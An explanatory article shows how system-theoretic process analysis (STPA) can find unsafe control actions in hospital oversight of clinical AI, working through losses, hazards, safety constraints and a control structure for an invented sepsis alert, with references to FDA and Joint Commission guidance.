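# Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis to Find Unsafe Control Actions in the Oversight of Clinical AI

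## Clinical AI oversight as a control problem

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm before any harm happens. Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for systems in which people, software and organisations jointly control something dangerous, such as an aircraft. Analysts using STPA look for decisions that would be unsafe and for what might lead a person or program to make them, whereas analysts using older methods mostly look for parts that might break.

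Clinical AI oversight consists largely of decisions, such as whether a nurse acts on an alert or dismisses it, and whether a hospital committee keeps a tool running or suspends it. The nurse or the committee can choose wrongly even when all the equipment works, so it helps to treat oversight as a control problem.

### The tools and their overseers

Hospitals use several kinds of AI. Risk scores estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate or fall. Image-reading software marks suspicious areas on a scan. Clinical decision support systems (CDSSs) give clinicians alerts, reminders or recommendations, some from fixed rules and some from machine learning. The newest tools are generative, and hospitals most often use them to draft clinical notes from recordings of consultations. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026)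 analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals and found that 81% used AI of some kind. Hospitals used it to draft notes (73%), predict inpatients' risks (70%), help read images (55%) and support decisions (54%).

Many parties share responsibility for these tools. Clinicians decide whether to act on the output, hospital committees choose tools and can withdraw them, vendors build and update them, accreditors inspect hospitals, and regulators control which medical devices may be sold. There are gaps between their responsibilities. In *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)*, Leveson, Thomas and colleagues point out that US rules do not explicitly require safety certification for most health software other than medical devices. Existing certification covers security, privacy, usability and data exchange.

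Local checks are common but patchy. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82% of the US hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, and 74% had tested for bias. After launch, 79% evaluated or monitored some models, but only 58% did so for all or most. These figures are self-reported, usually by the chief information officer, and 18% of respondents did not know whether any monitoring took place.

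In the same survey, 74% of hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Chang and colleagues liken this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the same models. But it could also mean that responsibility is diffuse, which Leveson and colleagues list among the factors that recur in accidents across industries. The number of accountable bodies is not enough to tell whether a hospital has overlapping checks or diffuse responsibility.

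The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a score that hundreds of US hospitals used, shows what can happen when nobody is clearly responsible for responding to a model's failures. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software*, a 2026 perspective article, recounts how outside researchers found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while alerting on 18% of all inpatients. They published the result, but publication alone gave neither the manufacturer nor the hospitals a defined duty to respond by a given date. Epic later replaced the model.

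### The sepsis alert example

The following sections use a single example. Its hospital, vendor, staff and events are invented to illustrate the method and are not evidence for anything.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. The hospital in the example has bought an AI sepsis alert from a vendor. The software reads vital signs and laboratory results from the electronic record and calculates a risk score for every inpatient. When the score passes a threshold, an alert appears on the nurse's screen. The nurse examines the patient and, if worried, calls a doctor, who can order blood cultures and antibiotics. The hospital's AI safety committee can retune the alert, restrict it to certain wards or suspend it. A device regulator oversees the vendor.

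Real tools of this kind are imperfect enough to make such a committee's work difficult. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using this version in August 2025. It performed better than its predecessor at every site, but with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. A nurse using such a tool gets several false alarms for each true one, and some septic patients never trigger an alert.

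### The control loop

STPA uses the same small diagram to describe every overseer, from the nurse to the regulator. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a workshop tutorial, sets out the diagram's parts, and the nurse who receives a sepsis alert can illustrate them.

The nurse is a *controller*, someone who makes decisions to direct something else. She directs the patient's treatment, which is the *controlled process*, through *control actions* such as calling the doctor for an urgent assessment. *Feedback* is the information she receives about the state of the patient and the treatment: blood pressure, laboratory results, what the patient tells her, and the alert. From this she forms a *process model*, her beliefs about whether the patient has an infection, whether the doctor already knows, and whether anyone has given antibiotics. A person's process model is their mental model. A program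 also has a process model, made up of stored values.

The process model matters because controllers act on what they believe. Suppose a sepsis alert appears at 2 a.m. for a man who had surgery the day before. The nurse has already answered five alerts this shift, all for patients without sepsis. She attributes his fast pulse to pain, gives him the painkiller he is due and does not call the doctor, but he has sepsis. Her decision is reasonable given her beliefs, and much of what made those beliefs wrong is outside her and would not be fixed by a reminder to take alerts seriously: the alert shows a score without reasons, repeated false alarms have made every alert less credible, and a worrying laboratory result is on a screen she had no reason to open.

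The same diagram fits the AI safety committee. Its controlled process is the alert and how staff use it, and its control actions are to retune, restrict or suspend the alert. Its feedback might include reports of missed cases and counts of dismissed alerts. Thomas takes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby four things that any controller must have: a goal, the power to affect the system, a way to find out the system's state, and a model of the system. A committee with full authority to suspend the alert but no figures on missed cases meets the second condition but not the third. This gives the 58% figure for monitoring some importance. If a hospital does not monitor an AI model after launch, the people in charge of it may be relying on what they believed when the hospital bought it.

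Leveson and colleagues want controls only on behaviour that would lead to harm, with room for judgement and adaptation everywhere else. They reject the idea that "control" means scripting what clinicians do.

### STAMP and accidents without failures

Every method of safety analysis rests on an accident model, a general account of why accidents happen. The traditional model is a chain of events in which a part fails, the failure triggers another, and eventually somebody is hurt. The remedy is to strengthen a link or add a backup. Thomas notes that such chains leave out, among other things, circular causes, influences that make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it, and the reasons behind a person's decision.

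STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, losses occur when a system does not adequately enforce its safety constraints, which are the conditions it must satisfy to stay out of danger. Enforcement can fail because a part breaks, but it can also fail when every part works as designed.

The standard illustration is the Mars Polar Lander, described in Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded, and the movement produced a brief sensor signal. Engineers expected this noise, and it was within specification. The software treated the signal as a sign of touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The lander fell and was destroyed. In the control loop, misleading feedback produced a false process model (the craft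 is on the ground), which led to a control action that was wrong in that context. More reliable legs or software would not have saved the craft, because neither had failed. The designers had not foreseen how the two would interact.

Organisations can produce the same kind of accident. Leveson draws on safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's analysis of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crew member responsible for closing the doors was asleep. The first officer, who normally stayed on deck to see them closed, had left early to keep to the schedule, which was common practice. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light, so he assumed they were shut. Earlier choices about the ship's design, the berth, the cargo and the timetable also contributed to the accident.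 Different people had made these choices, each using the information they had and without knowing how the choices would combine.

A ward can fail in this way too. In the constructed hospital, suppose the software scores the patient correctly, the laboratory returns results within its target time, the nurse finishes an urgent medication round before turning to the alert, as ward policy allows, and the doctor arrives within the permitted hour. The antibiotics still come too late because nobody has added up the delays. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review of AI in sepsis care, makes the general point that even accurate models can fail when alerts do not fit clinical roles, timing and decision points.

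Leveson calls safety a property of the whole system. The safety of an alert threshold can't be judged by inspecting the software alone, because it also depends on the patients, the staffing and the speed of the laboratory. The results of Wong and colleagues show part of this dependence. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alert would have to trigger at a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, although both had tuned the model on their own patients. A threshold copied from one site would behave quite differently at the other.

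### Safety and reliability

In engineering, reliability is the probability that something performs its specified function for a given time under given conditions. Safety is the absence of losses. Leveson and colleagues use a pharmacy case to distinguish the two, which people often treat as the same.

An electronic record might automatically hide certain fields from the pharmacist, including the patient's allergies, perhaps to avoid a crowded screen. A physician prescribes the usual drug for the condition, the system transmits the prescription, the pharmacist fills it, and the patient takes it. If the patient is allergic to the drug, it harms them even though every step was reliable and the software consistently hid the allergy information, as it was designed to do.

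Testing the software against its specification would reveal nothing wrong, because the flaw is in the specification. The software would be unreliable only if it sometimes showed the allergy and sometimes did not, given the same inputs. A backup copy would not help, because it would hide the same field. Whether a prescription is harmless or dangerous depends on context, in this case the drug and the patient's allergy, and one can measure reliability without considering context.

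Conversely, Leveson observes that operators who depart from procedure are by definition unreliable, yet sometimes prevent an accident by doing so. An example would be a nurse who calls the doctor about a patient who looks ill to her but whose score is below the threshold. Reliability still matters, because an ordinary failure can also put patients in danger, for example if the server that runs the sepsis alert goes down and nobody notices.

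A sepsis model with fixed parameters behaves like the software in the pharmacy case: the same inputs give the same score, and missing a patient is not a malfunction. A generative tool that drafts notes may produce different text from the same recording, so it can also be unreliable in the strict sense. For both tools, a good accuracy figure does not show whether the staff who use the output will keep patients safe.

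### From software safety to STPA

Leveson came to the subject by accident. In the preface to *Engineering a Safer World*, she recalls that in her first week as a computer science lecturer, a safety engineer at Hughes Aircraft phoned her about a torpedo project and a new problem he called "software safety". She knew nothing about it but agreed to have a look. She later studied the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

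Leveson writes that by about 2000 she had become discouraged. Engineers were diligently applying techniques such as fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to combinations of failures, but this seemed to do little to reduce accidents. She concluded that the techniques relied on faulty assumptions from a time when machines were simpler and had few digital parts. Her alternative, STAMP, drew on systems theory, the System Safety movement among American aerospace engineers of the 1950s, and Rasmussen's work in Europe. She published STAMP in 2004 and gave a full account of it and STPA in the 2011 book. There she calls the approach "more effective, less expensive, and easier to use" than existing techniques, but this is her assessment of her own work and needs independent support.

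The book numbers only two steps in STPA, one to identify hazardous control actions and one to find their causes, and treats the preparation for them separately. Later guidance, including the *STPA Handbook*, in which Leveson introduces the method to practitioners, counts the preparation as well. That makes four steps:

1. **Define the purpose of the analysis.** The team agrees with the stakeholders which losses to prevent, which hazards (roughly, states of the system that can lead to those losses) to study, and where the system's boundary lies.
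2. **Model the control structure.** The team draws the hierarchy of controllers, with the control actions that run down it and the feedback that runs up.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each control action, the team looks for contexts in which giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or applying it for the wrong length of time would lead to a hazard.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** The team works out what could cause each unsafe control action, such as a false belief or missing feedback, and what could keep a sound decision from taking effect.

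## Losses, hazards and safety constraints

In the first step of STPA, the team writes short lists of losses, hazards and safety constraints. Everything the team finds later has to trace back to these lists, so a badly worded entry can distort the whole analysis. The definitions below come from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018).

### From losses to constraints

A *loss* "involves something of value to stakeholders". Death and injury are losses, as are property damage, pollution, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information if the stakeholders find them unacceptable. To identify losses, Leveson and Thomas suggest naming the stakeholders, asking what each of them values, and turning each value into a loss. The description of a loss should not mention a part of the system or a cause such as human error.

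A *hazard* is "a system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss when combined with "a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions". What counts as a system state depends on where the team draws the boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers have some control over and leaving the rest in the environment. In their example of a nuclear power plant, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how close the nearest city is. Engineers can control the release but not the wind, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. If the wind carries the material away from the city, the hazard has still occurred, even though nobody dies.

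A hazard must also be something the team wants to prevent altogether, which rules out states the system needs to do its job. For example, "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight can crash, because an aircraft has to fly to be useful. Leveson and Thomas warn against using words like "unsafe" in a hazard because they don't specify the dangerous condition. They also suggest combining hazards if the list grows beyond about seven to ten.

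A *safety constraint* specifies "system conditions or behaviors that need to be satisfied to prevent hazards". The team usually gets one by inverting a hazard. If the hazard is that aircraft fly too close together, the constraint is that they must keep the minimum separation. Other constraints specify what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. If two aircraft come too close, someone or something must detect it and act to prevent a collision. Neither constraint includes a collision avoidance system, because choosing a solution this early could hide a better one.

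The team lists each hazard with the losses it can lead to, and each constraint with the hazards it prevents. Anyone who questions a requirement can then trace it back to a loss, and if the stakeholders have ranked the losses, the team can rank its findings in the same order. SAE International published a formal standard for this work in 2025, the *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries*. *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025) explains that the standard fixes the terminology and requires teams to document what each sub-step produces. A hospital following it would therefore have a written list of losses that outsiders could challenge.

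### Hazards of the sepsis alert

In the constructed example, the system consists of the alert, the patients' sepsis care, the nurses and doctors, the AI safety committee, the vendor and the regulator. The environment includes the infections that patients develop and how quickly they progress. The stakeholders agree on three losses:

- **L-1:** A patient dies or suffers serious injury.
- **L-2:** Some groups of patients get worse sepsis care than others.
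- **L-3:** Nurses or doctors burn out.

The team then writes four hazards and inverts each into a constraint.

| Hazard | Losses | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **H-1:** A patient with sepsis goes without treatment for longer than the hospital's time limit. | L-1, L-2 | **SC-1:** Patients with sepsis must receive treatment within the time limit. |
| **H-2:** A patient stays on sepsis treatment after test results have ruled sepsis out. | L-1 | **SC-2:** Sepsis treatment must end once test results have ruled sepsis out. |
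| **H-3:** Responding to alerts takes more staff time than a ward can spare from its other patients. | L-1, L-3 | **SC-3:** The work that alerts create must stay within the staff time a ward can spare. |
| **H-4:** The alert stays in use on a ward, or for a group of patients, where its performance is below the agreed limit. | L-1, L-2, L-3 | **SC-4:** The alert must not stay in use where its performance is below the agreed limit. |

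The team first wrote the hazard about unnecessary treatment as "a patient without sepsis receives antibiotics". But doctors often have to start antibiotics before the blood culture results arrive, and some of those patients will turn out not to have sepsis. A hospital that always waited for certainty would treat septic patients too late. Giving antibiotics to some patients without sepsis is therefore part of normal work, as being in flight is for an aircraft, so the team narrowed the hazard to treatment that continues after the reason for it has gone.

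H-4 is a hazard of oversight itself. Suppose the alert starts missing more cases after a software update and nobody measures the change. The nurses may spot the septic patients unaided for some weeks, so that no one is harmed. The hazard is still present during those weeks, and it leads to a loss when a patient arrives with early symptoms that are hard to see.

H-4 counts a badly performing alert as a hazard because the system includes the committee, the vendor and the regulator, who are there partly to keep a substandard alert out of use. If the system were just the ward, the alert's poor performance would only be a cause of late treatment. H-4 describes a state of the wider system, whether it results from drift, a faulty update or a report that never reached the committee. It mentions a component, which Leveson and Thomas advise against, and a stricter team could make it a sub-hazard of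 H-1. The example keeps it separate because otherwise the committee could let the alert deteriorate without any hazard occurring until a patient had gone untreated.

The "agreed limit" in SC-4 needs a measure and a number. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" in constraints where engineers haven't yet set a number. The hospital could do the same, but it can't enforce SC-4 until someone fills the number in. The limit might combine a minimum share of sepsis cases caught with a maximum share of false alarms. A hospital-wide average would not be enough, because it could hide poor results on one ward.

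The team adds a constraint, SC-5, for when H-4 occurs anyway. The hospital must find out within an agreed time and make sure that staff have another way to identify septic patients. SC-5 does not specify whether the hospital does this with a dashboard, regular case reviews or something else.

### Hazards and their causes

STPA treats component failures and human mistakes as possible causes of hazards, not as hazards themselves. If the server running the sepsis alert crashes, treatment may be late, or a nurse may notice that the patient is ill and call the doctor in time. Leveson and Thomas list "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" among the causes that analysts often mistake for hazards. Analysts can check a hazard by asking whether its wording holds regardless of the cause. "A patient with sepsis goes without treatment" holds whether the cause is a crashed server, a dismissed alert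 or a slow laboratory.

Published hazards are not always specific enough. *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to clinical decision support at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The report's first hazard is "Patient receives less than acceptable standard of care". This meets the definition of a hazard because it is a state to be prevented, can lead to injury, and names no component or cause. But "less than acceptable" is not much more specific than "unsafe", so two clinicians could look at the same case and disagree about whether the hazard had occurred.

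The sub-hazards in the Veterans Affairs study are more specific, but one of them, that users misinterpret the data, is a cause rather than a hazard. Thomas and colleagues trace it to patient injury and loss of reputation, but they place it under a broader hazard, software that is not usable in clinical settings, which they trace only to burnout, throughput and cost. Ranking the findings by the broader hazard would therefore give misinterpreted data too low a priority. Thomas co-wrote the *Handbook*, so even experts seem to find its rules hard to follow consistently.

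Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, studied software that helps clinicians distinguish diseased from healthy cases. The first hazard they list is that the clinician relies too heavily on the system, which they equate with automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny. This wording has some merit because they analysed only the interaction between clinician and software, leaving out data quality and algorithmic failures. Within that narrow boundary, over-reliance looks like a state of the system, and it will lead to harm whenever the software is wrong.

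Over-reliance is better treated as a cause, because it describes how one person in the system behaves and explains why a diagnosis might be wrong. Hagiwara and colleagues treat inaccurate diagnoses as a loss. It would be more useful to make the wrong diagnosis the hazard, harm to the patient the loss, and over-reliance one possible cause.

The most serious problem with listing a cause as a hazard is that the team stops looking for other causes. A patient can get a wrong diagnosis because the software analysed someone else's scan, or because the clinician and the software independently made the same mistake. Neither case involves over-reliance, so an analysis that starts from over-reliance could miss both.

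The constraints are weaker as well. Inverting the hazard gives "Clinician must not rely too heavily on CADx system", where CADx stands for computer-aided diagnosis. This applies only to the clinician and requires nothing of the vendor or the hospital. It also doesn't define "too heavily". The study lists the opposite, an aversion to algorithms, as another hazard, so the clinician must rely on the software neither too much nor too little. A hazard about wrong diagnoses would supply a standard, because the right amount of reliance is the amount that prevents misdiagnosis.

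Finally, treating automation bias as a hazard makes the last step of STPA circular. Automation bias is a plausible explanation for an unsafe decision, but a team that has already listed it as the hazard ends up using automation bias to explain automation bias.

### The same words in medical device regulation

The vendor's engineers will probably use some of these words differently. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment (ISO, 2019). A *hazard* is a "potential source of harm", and a *hazardous situation* is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO confirmed in March 2025 that this edition remains current.

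Harm under ISO 14971 is narrower than loss in STPA, which can include a damaged reputation or unequal treatment. The two meanings of "hazard" differ more than this. Radiation in radiotherapy is a hazard under ISO 14971 because it can injure people, but it is not one in STPA because the machine needs radiation to treat anyone. Leveson and Thomas instead describe the hazard as a dose that is wrong in amount, location or timing, which is closer to a hazardous situation under ISO 14971.

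Software makes the mismatch worse. *Hazard and hazardous situation*, an article by the medical device consultancy Johner Institute, points out that the standard's examples of hazards include incorrect information as well as electricity and radiation. This confuses manufacturers, because a wrong display cannot injure anyone directly. A vendor could reasonably record an incorrect sepsis score as a hazard, while the hospital's STPA team would record it as a possible cause of late treatment. The two teams need to compare their definitions of "hazard" before they merge their lists.

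STPA's first step does not assess risk. A manufacturer following ISO 14971 estimates the probability and severity of each harm and compares the result with its criteria for acceptable risk. An STPA team instead lists a state as a hazard if it would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Risk control under ISO 14971 means reducing risk to a specified level or keeping it there, whereas a safety constraint in STPA is a condition that the system must meet.

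Hagiwara and colleagues argue that ISO 14971 does not fully capture risks from the interaction between clinicians and AI. They are partly right, because the standard is written mainly for manufacturers and does not cover decisions about using a device in a particular clinical procedure. But its scope includes usability, and it requires manufacturers to consider misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". A vendor could record over-reliance on a sepsis score as misuse of this kind. The larger gap is that a vendor's risk file is unlikely to analyse the decisions of the hospital's committee and the regulator.

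### Choosing the losses

STPA does not specify which losses to include. Leveson and Thomas write that management, government regulations or customers may define them, and that stakeholders are the "ultimate decision makers". This does not settle who counts as a stakeholder or what to do when stakeholders disagree, so the choice of losses is a value judgement.

Thomas and colleagues list clinician burnout as a loss. Nurses and doctors are stakeholders too, which is a reason to count burnout as a loss even when no patient is harmed. One could instead argue that burnout matters only because exhausted staff make mistakes, and list it among the causes of patient harm. The choice affects what the analysis finds. For example, the committee might lower the alert threshold, which catches a few more septic patients but doubles the number of alerts. If burnout is not a loss, the extra strain on nurses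 counts only once it starts to harm patients.

Unequal care is easier to overlook. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on AI ethics assurance, gives loss of fairness as an example of an STPA loss, but neither the Veterans Affairs study nor the computer-aided diagnosis study lists it. Their other losses would cover some of the problem, since an injury to a patient counts whatever group the patient belongs to. But suppose the stakeholders have agreed that the alert must catch at least 60% of sepsis cases, and it catches 75% in one group and 62% in another. Both groups meet the minimum, so the gap counts as a finding only if the stakeholders have listed unequal care as a loss. In the sepsis example they have, so the agreed limit must also include a maximum gap between groups.

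Thomas and colleagues include cost, reputation and throughput as losses, whereas ISO 14971 excludes business risk. Cost is the hardest of the three to decide on. A hospital that runs out of money cannot treat anyone, which is a good reason to include it. But suspending an expensive alert could then count as a hazard in its own right, which would give the committee a safety argument for keeping a poor tool. Including reputation carries a similar danger, since a hospital can protect its reputation by keeping quiet about missed cases. Ranking patient injury first would help. The stakeholders in the sepsis example leave cost out and record the exclusion, as Leveson and Thomas advise for any excluded loss. The committee can still consider cost when it makes decisions, but it cannot present a saving as a safety measure.

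Neither the committee, whose own decisions are under analysis, nor the analysts should choose the losses alone. Leveson and Thomas allow the facilitator, the STPA expert who guides the team, to draft the first list, and they note that hazard lists can often be reused within an industry. Reusing a list saves time, but the list reflects someone else's value judgements. If the hospital copied the Veterans Affairs losses, it would leave out unequal care without anyone having decided to.

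ISO acknowledges that stakeholders differ over which risks are acceptable, and that people may view a risk differently if it is involuntary or falls on a vulnerable group. But it leaves the manufacturer to set the criteria. A hospital could do better by having patients, nurses and doctors propose the losses and having its board approve them, with legal requirements as a minimum. Patients especially need to be involved because they suffer most of the harm and have no authority over the alert.

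## Drawing the control structure from clinician to regulator

In the second step of STPA, the team works out who is responsible for enforcing the safety constraints by drawing a *control structure*, which Leveson and Thomas define as "a system model that is composed of feedback control loops". Each loop has the same parts as the nurse's loop described earlier. The loops form a hierarchy in which the committee directs the alert, the hospital board directs the committee, and an accreditor has some power over the hospital as a whole.

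### The modelling procedure

A team drawing the structure of an existing hospital can work in this order:

1. List the controllers. For each safety constraint, ask which people, organisations or programs have to act for it to hold.
2. Write down what each controller is responsible for, and note the constraint that each responsibility serves.
3. Place the controllers by authority, with each one above whatever it directs.
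4. Draw each control action as an arrow pointing down, and the feedback that already exists as arrows pointing up.
5. State what each controller must know to carry out its responsibilities, and add any feedback that is missing.
6. Refine the diagram by splitting boxes and arrows where the detail matters.

Working out what a controller must know often reveals missing feedback. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with aircraft brakes. The flight crew must switch off the automatic brake controller if it malfunctions, so they need feedback that shows when it is malfunctioning. Similarly, the AI safety committee must take the alert out of use wherever performance falls below the agreed limit, so it needs to know how well the alert performs on each ward and for each group of patients.

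The first drawing should be simple. Leveson and Thomas start by treating two or three pilots as one "flight crew", and say a team can begin with just one controller, one control action and one controlled process. The hospital's first draft might have only four boxes: ward staff, hospital management, vendor and regulator. The team soon has to split "ward staff", because the alert goes to the nurse but only the doctor can order antibiotics.

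The team could also split the committee into several boxes. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes a governance body with overall responsibility for AI and a deployment team for each tool. The deployment team includes someone who knows the clinical work and someone who knows the software, even if a vendor supplies the tool. A separate governance team oversees the deployment. Separate boxes are worth drawing if these groups make different decisions or receive different information; otherwise one box is enough.

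Labels should describe what an arrow conveys. "Suspend the alert on a ward" is a good label, while "instruction" is too vague and "email to the IT department" describes the medium instead of the command. An arrow means that a way of giving the command exists or that somebody plans to create one, not that anyone obeys. Leveson and Thomas add that disregarding a command is sometimes right, if following it would lead to a loss that nobody foresaw.

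### Organisation charts and workflow maps

A control structure needs more than a hospital's organisation chart, which shows only who manages whom within one employer. The chart leaves out the vendor, the regulator and software, and it shows no feedback. It can also mislead about authority. A ward nurse usually reports to a nurse manager, but the doctor's order determines whether the nurse gives a patient antibiotics. Vertical position in a control structure represents authority over what happens in the system, so the doctor goes above the nurse despite not being the nurse's manager.

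A workflow map shows steps in order: the alert appears, the nurse examines the patient, the doctor orders antibiotics and the nurse gives them. The committee may have chosen the alert's threshold six months earlier. That choice determined whether an alert would appear, but the map leaves it out because it is not a step in the sequence.

A control structure has no time axis, so it would not show several short delays adding up to late antibiotics. Leveson and Thomas note that it does not usually capture physical relationships such as distance either. If the only screen that shows alerts is at the far end of the ward, the team has to record this separately. The workflow map remains useful for such details, and nurses and doctors should check both diagrams against what they actually do.

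Sometimes drawing the control structure is enough to expose a flaw. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers who lack the feedback they need, feedback that goes to people who can't act on it, and controllers who can give conflicting commands to the same component. In the constructed hospital, nobody had noticed such a flaw until the team tried to draw the arrow for false alarm reports. Nurses send these reports to the IT help desk, which has no power to change the threshold. The committee has that power but never sees the reports.

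### The sepsis alert's control structure

The table below shows the team's control structure, from the bottom of the hierarchy to the top. It includes the feedback the controllers need, whether or not the hospital collects it yet.

| Controller | Responsibility | Control actions | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nurse** | Notice patients who may have sepsis, get them assessed and give the treatment ordered (SC-1) | Call the doctor for an urgent assessment; dismiss an alert; give antibiotics | Alerts; vital signs; laboratory results; what the patient says; the doctor's orders | Whether the patient may have an infection, whether the doctor knows, whether treatment has started |
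| **Doctor** | Diagnose sepsis, start treatment in time and end it once tests rule sepsis out (SC-1, SC-2) | Order blood cultures and antibiotics; change or stop treatment | The nurse's call; examination; test results; the record of doses given | How likely sepsis is, what treatment the patient is getting, which patient is most urgent |
| **AI safety committee** | Keep the alert's performance and workload within limits, and make sure staff can find septic patients without it (SC-3, SC-4, SC-5) | Retune, restrict or suspend the alert; accept or refuse updates; set rules for responding to alerts; order manual screening | Missed cases and false alarms by ward and patient group; dismissed alerts; staff time spent; staff reports; the vendor's notices | How well the alert works now, which version is running, how staff use it |
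| **Hospital board** | Give the committee the authority, money and information it needs (SC-3, SC-4, SC-5) | Appoint the committee; approve the performance limits; fund monitoring; order a review | Committee reports; serious incidents; audit reports; the accreditor's findings | Whether the committee is in control of the alert |
| **Vendor** | Supply software that performs as claimed and correct its faults (SC-4) | Offer updates; switch off a faulty version; issue instructions and warnings | Hospitals' performance data and complaints; the regulator's decisions | How the alert performs at each hospital, and with which version and settings |
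| **Accreditor** | Check that the hospital manages risks to patients (SC-4, SC-5) | Grant or withhold accreditation; require corrections | Inspections; hospital documents; complaints | Whether the hospital's safety controls exist and work |
| **Regulator** | Keep unsafe devices off the market (SC-4) | Authorise or refuse the device and planned changes to it; act against a vendor that breaks the rules | The vendor's submissions; incident reports; inspections | Whether the device on sale matches the one it authorised, and whether it is harming patients |

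The hierarchy has two branches. The regulator directs the vendor and the accreditor directs the hospital, but neither the regulator nor the accreditor directs the other. The branches meet at the alert, which both the vendor and the committee can change.

Leveson and Thomas advise reviewing the responsibilities for conflicts and gaps, and the team finds a gap in its first draft. SC-5 requires staff to have another way to identify septic patients if the alert is performing badly. In the draft, the committee can suspend the alert, but nobody is responsible for providing an alternative. The team gives the committee this responsibility and a new control action, which is to order the wards to screen patients by hand.

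The table lists the nurse's call to the doctor twice, as her control action on the patient's treatment and as feedback to the doctor. Calling is her main way of directing the treatment, and she can make the wrong decision about whether to call. Counting the call as a control action is debatable, though, because she has no authority over the doctor. Leveson and Thomas treat a pilot's emergency declaration as feedback because pilots have no authority over air traffic control, even though air traffic control has to respond.

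### Binding commands and advice

What the regulator and accreditor can order depends on the country. In the United States, the device regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a statute determines which decision support software it oversees. Congress amended the definition of a medical device in 2016 to exclude software that meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them:

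- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

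Sepsis alerts do not qualify for the exclusion. FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm. Such software gives a specific diagnostic output or directive and supports time-critical decisions. FDA reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. The regulator in the example would therefore have authority over the vendor in the US.

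The guidance is not binding. FDA describes it as the agency's current thinking and explains that "should" means recommended, not required. The binding commands are the statute, the regulations and FDA's decision on a particular device. Guidance still belongs on the diagram because it affects what the vendor believes FDA will accept, but the team should label it as advice.

FDA controls changes to a device through both advice and binding commands. A manufacturer must normally make a new submission to FDA before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets FDA approve future changes in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop,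 validate and implement them, and assess their impact. The manufacturer may depart from this advice when it writes the plan, but it must follow the plan once FDA has authorised it. In the December 2024 version of the guidance, FDA warned that deviating from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded". FDA can respond by seizing devices or seeking an injunction.

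Such a plan lets the vendor make certain changes without asking FDA each time. The vendor documents each change in its own quality system, so FDA may know less about the version in use than about the one it reviewed. But the law allows FDA to require notice if a device does not function as intended under the plan.

The FDA addresses both documents to industry and its own staff, and neither covers when a hospital should suspend an alert. Joyce and colleagues add that federal oversight of clinical AI is split among several bodies, including the Department of Health and Human Services' Office for Civil Rights and the office responsible for health IT, and that states are passing their own laws. A team may therefore need to split the "Regulator" box too.

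The accreditor's powers are harder to classify because some of its guidance is voluntary. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. Under this guidance, according to Joyce and colleagues, unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses are patient safety events. A hospital that followed it would investigate a badly performing sepsis alert before it harmed anyone. The Joint Commission can withhold accreditation from a hospital that fails its ordinary standards, so the table's "require corrections" covers those standards but not the AI guidance, which is advisory.

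Joyce and colleagues also advise hospitals to name who is accountable for each tool, set out how staff should escalate problems, and plan how to pause a tool in an emergency. They say that clear accountability for individual tools is often lacking. Their paper draws on a workshop and discussions with hospital leaders, developers and regulators, so it reports informed opinion and does not test whether these measures work. The recommendations become binding on a hospital's staff if its board adopts them as policy.

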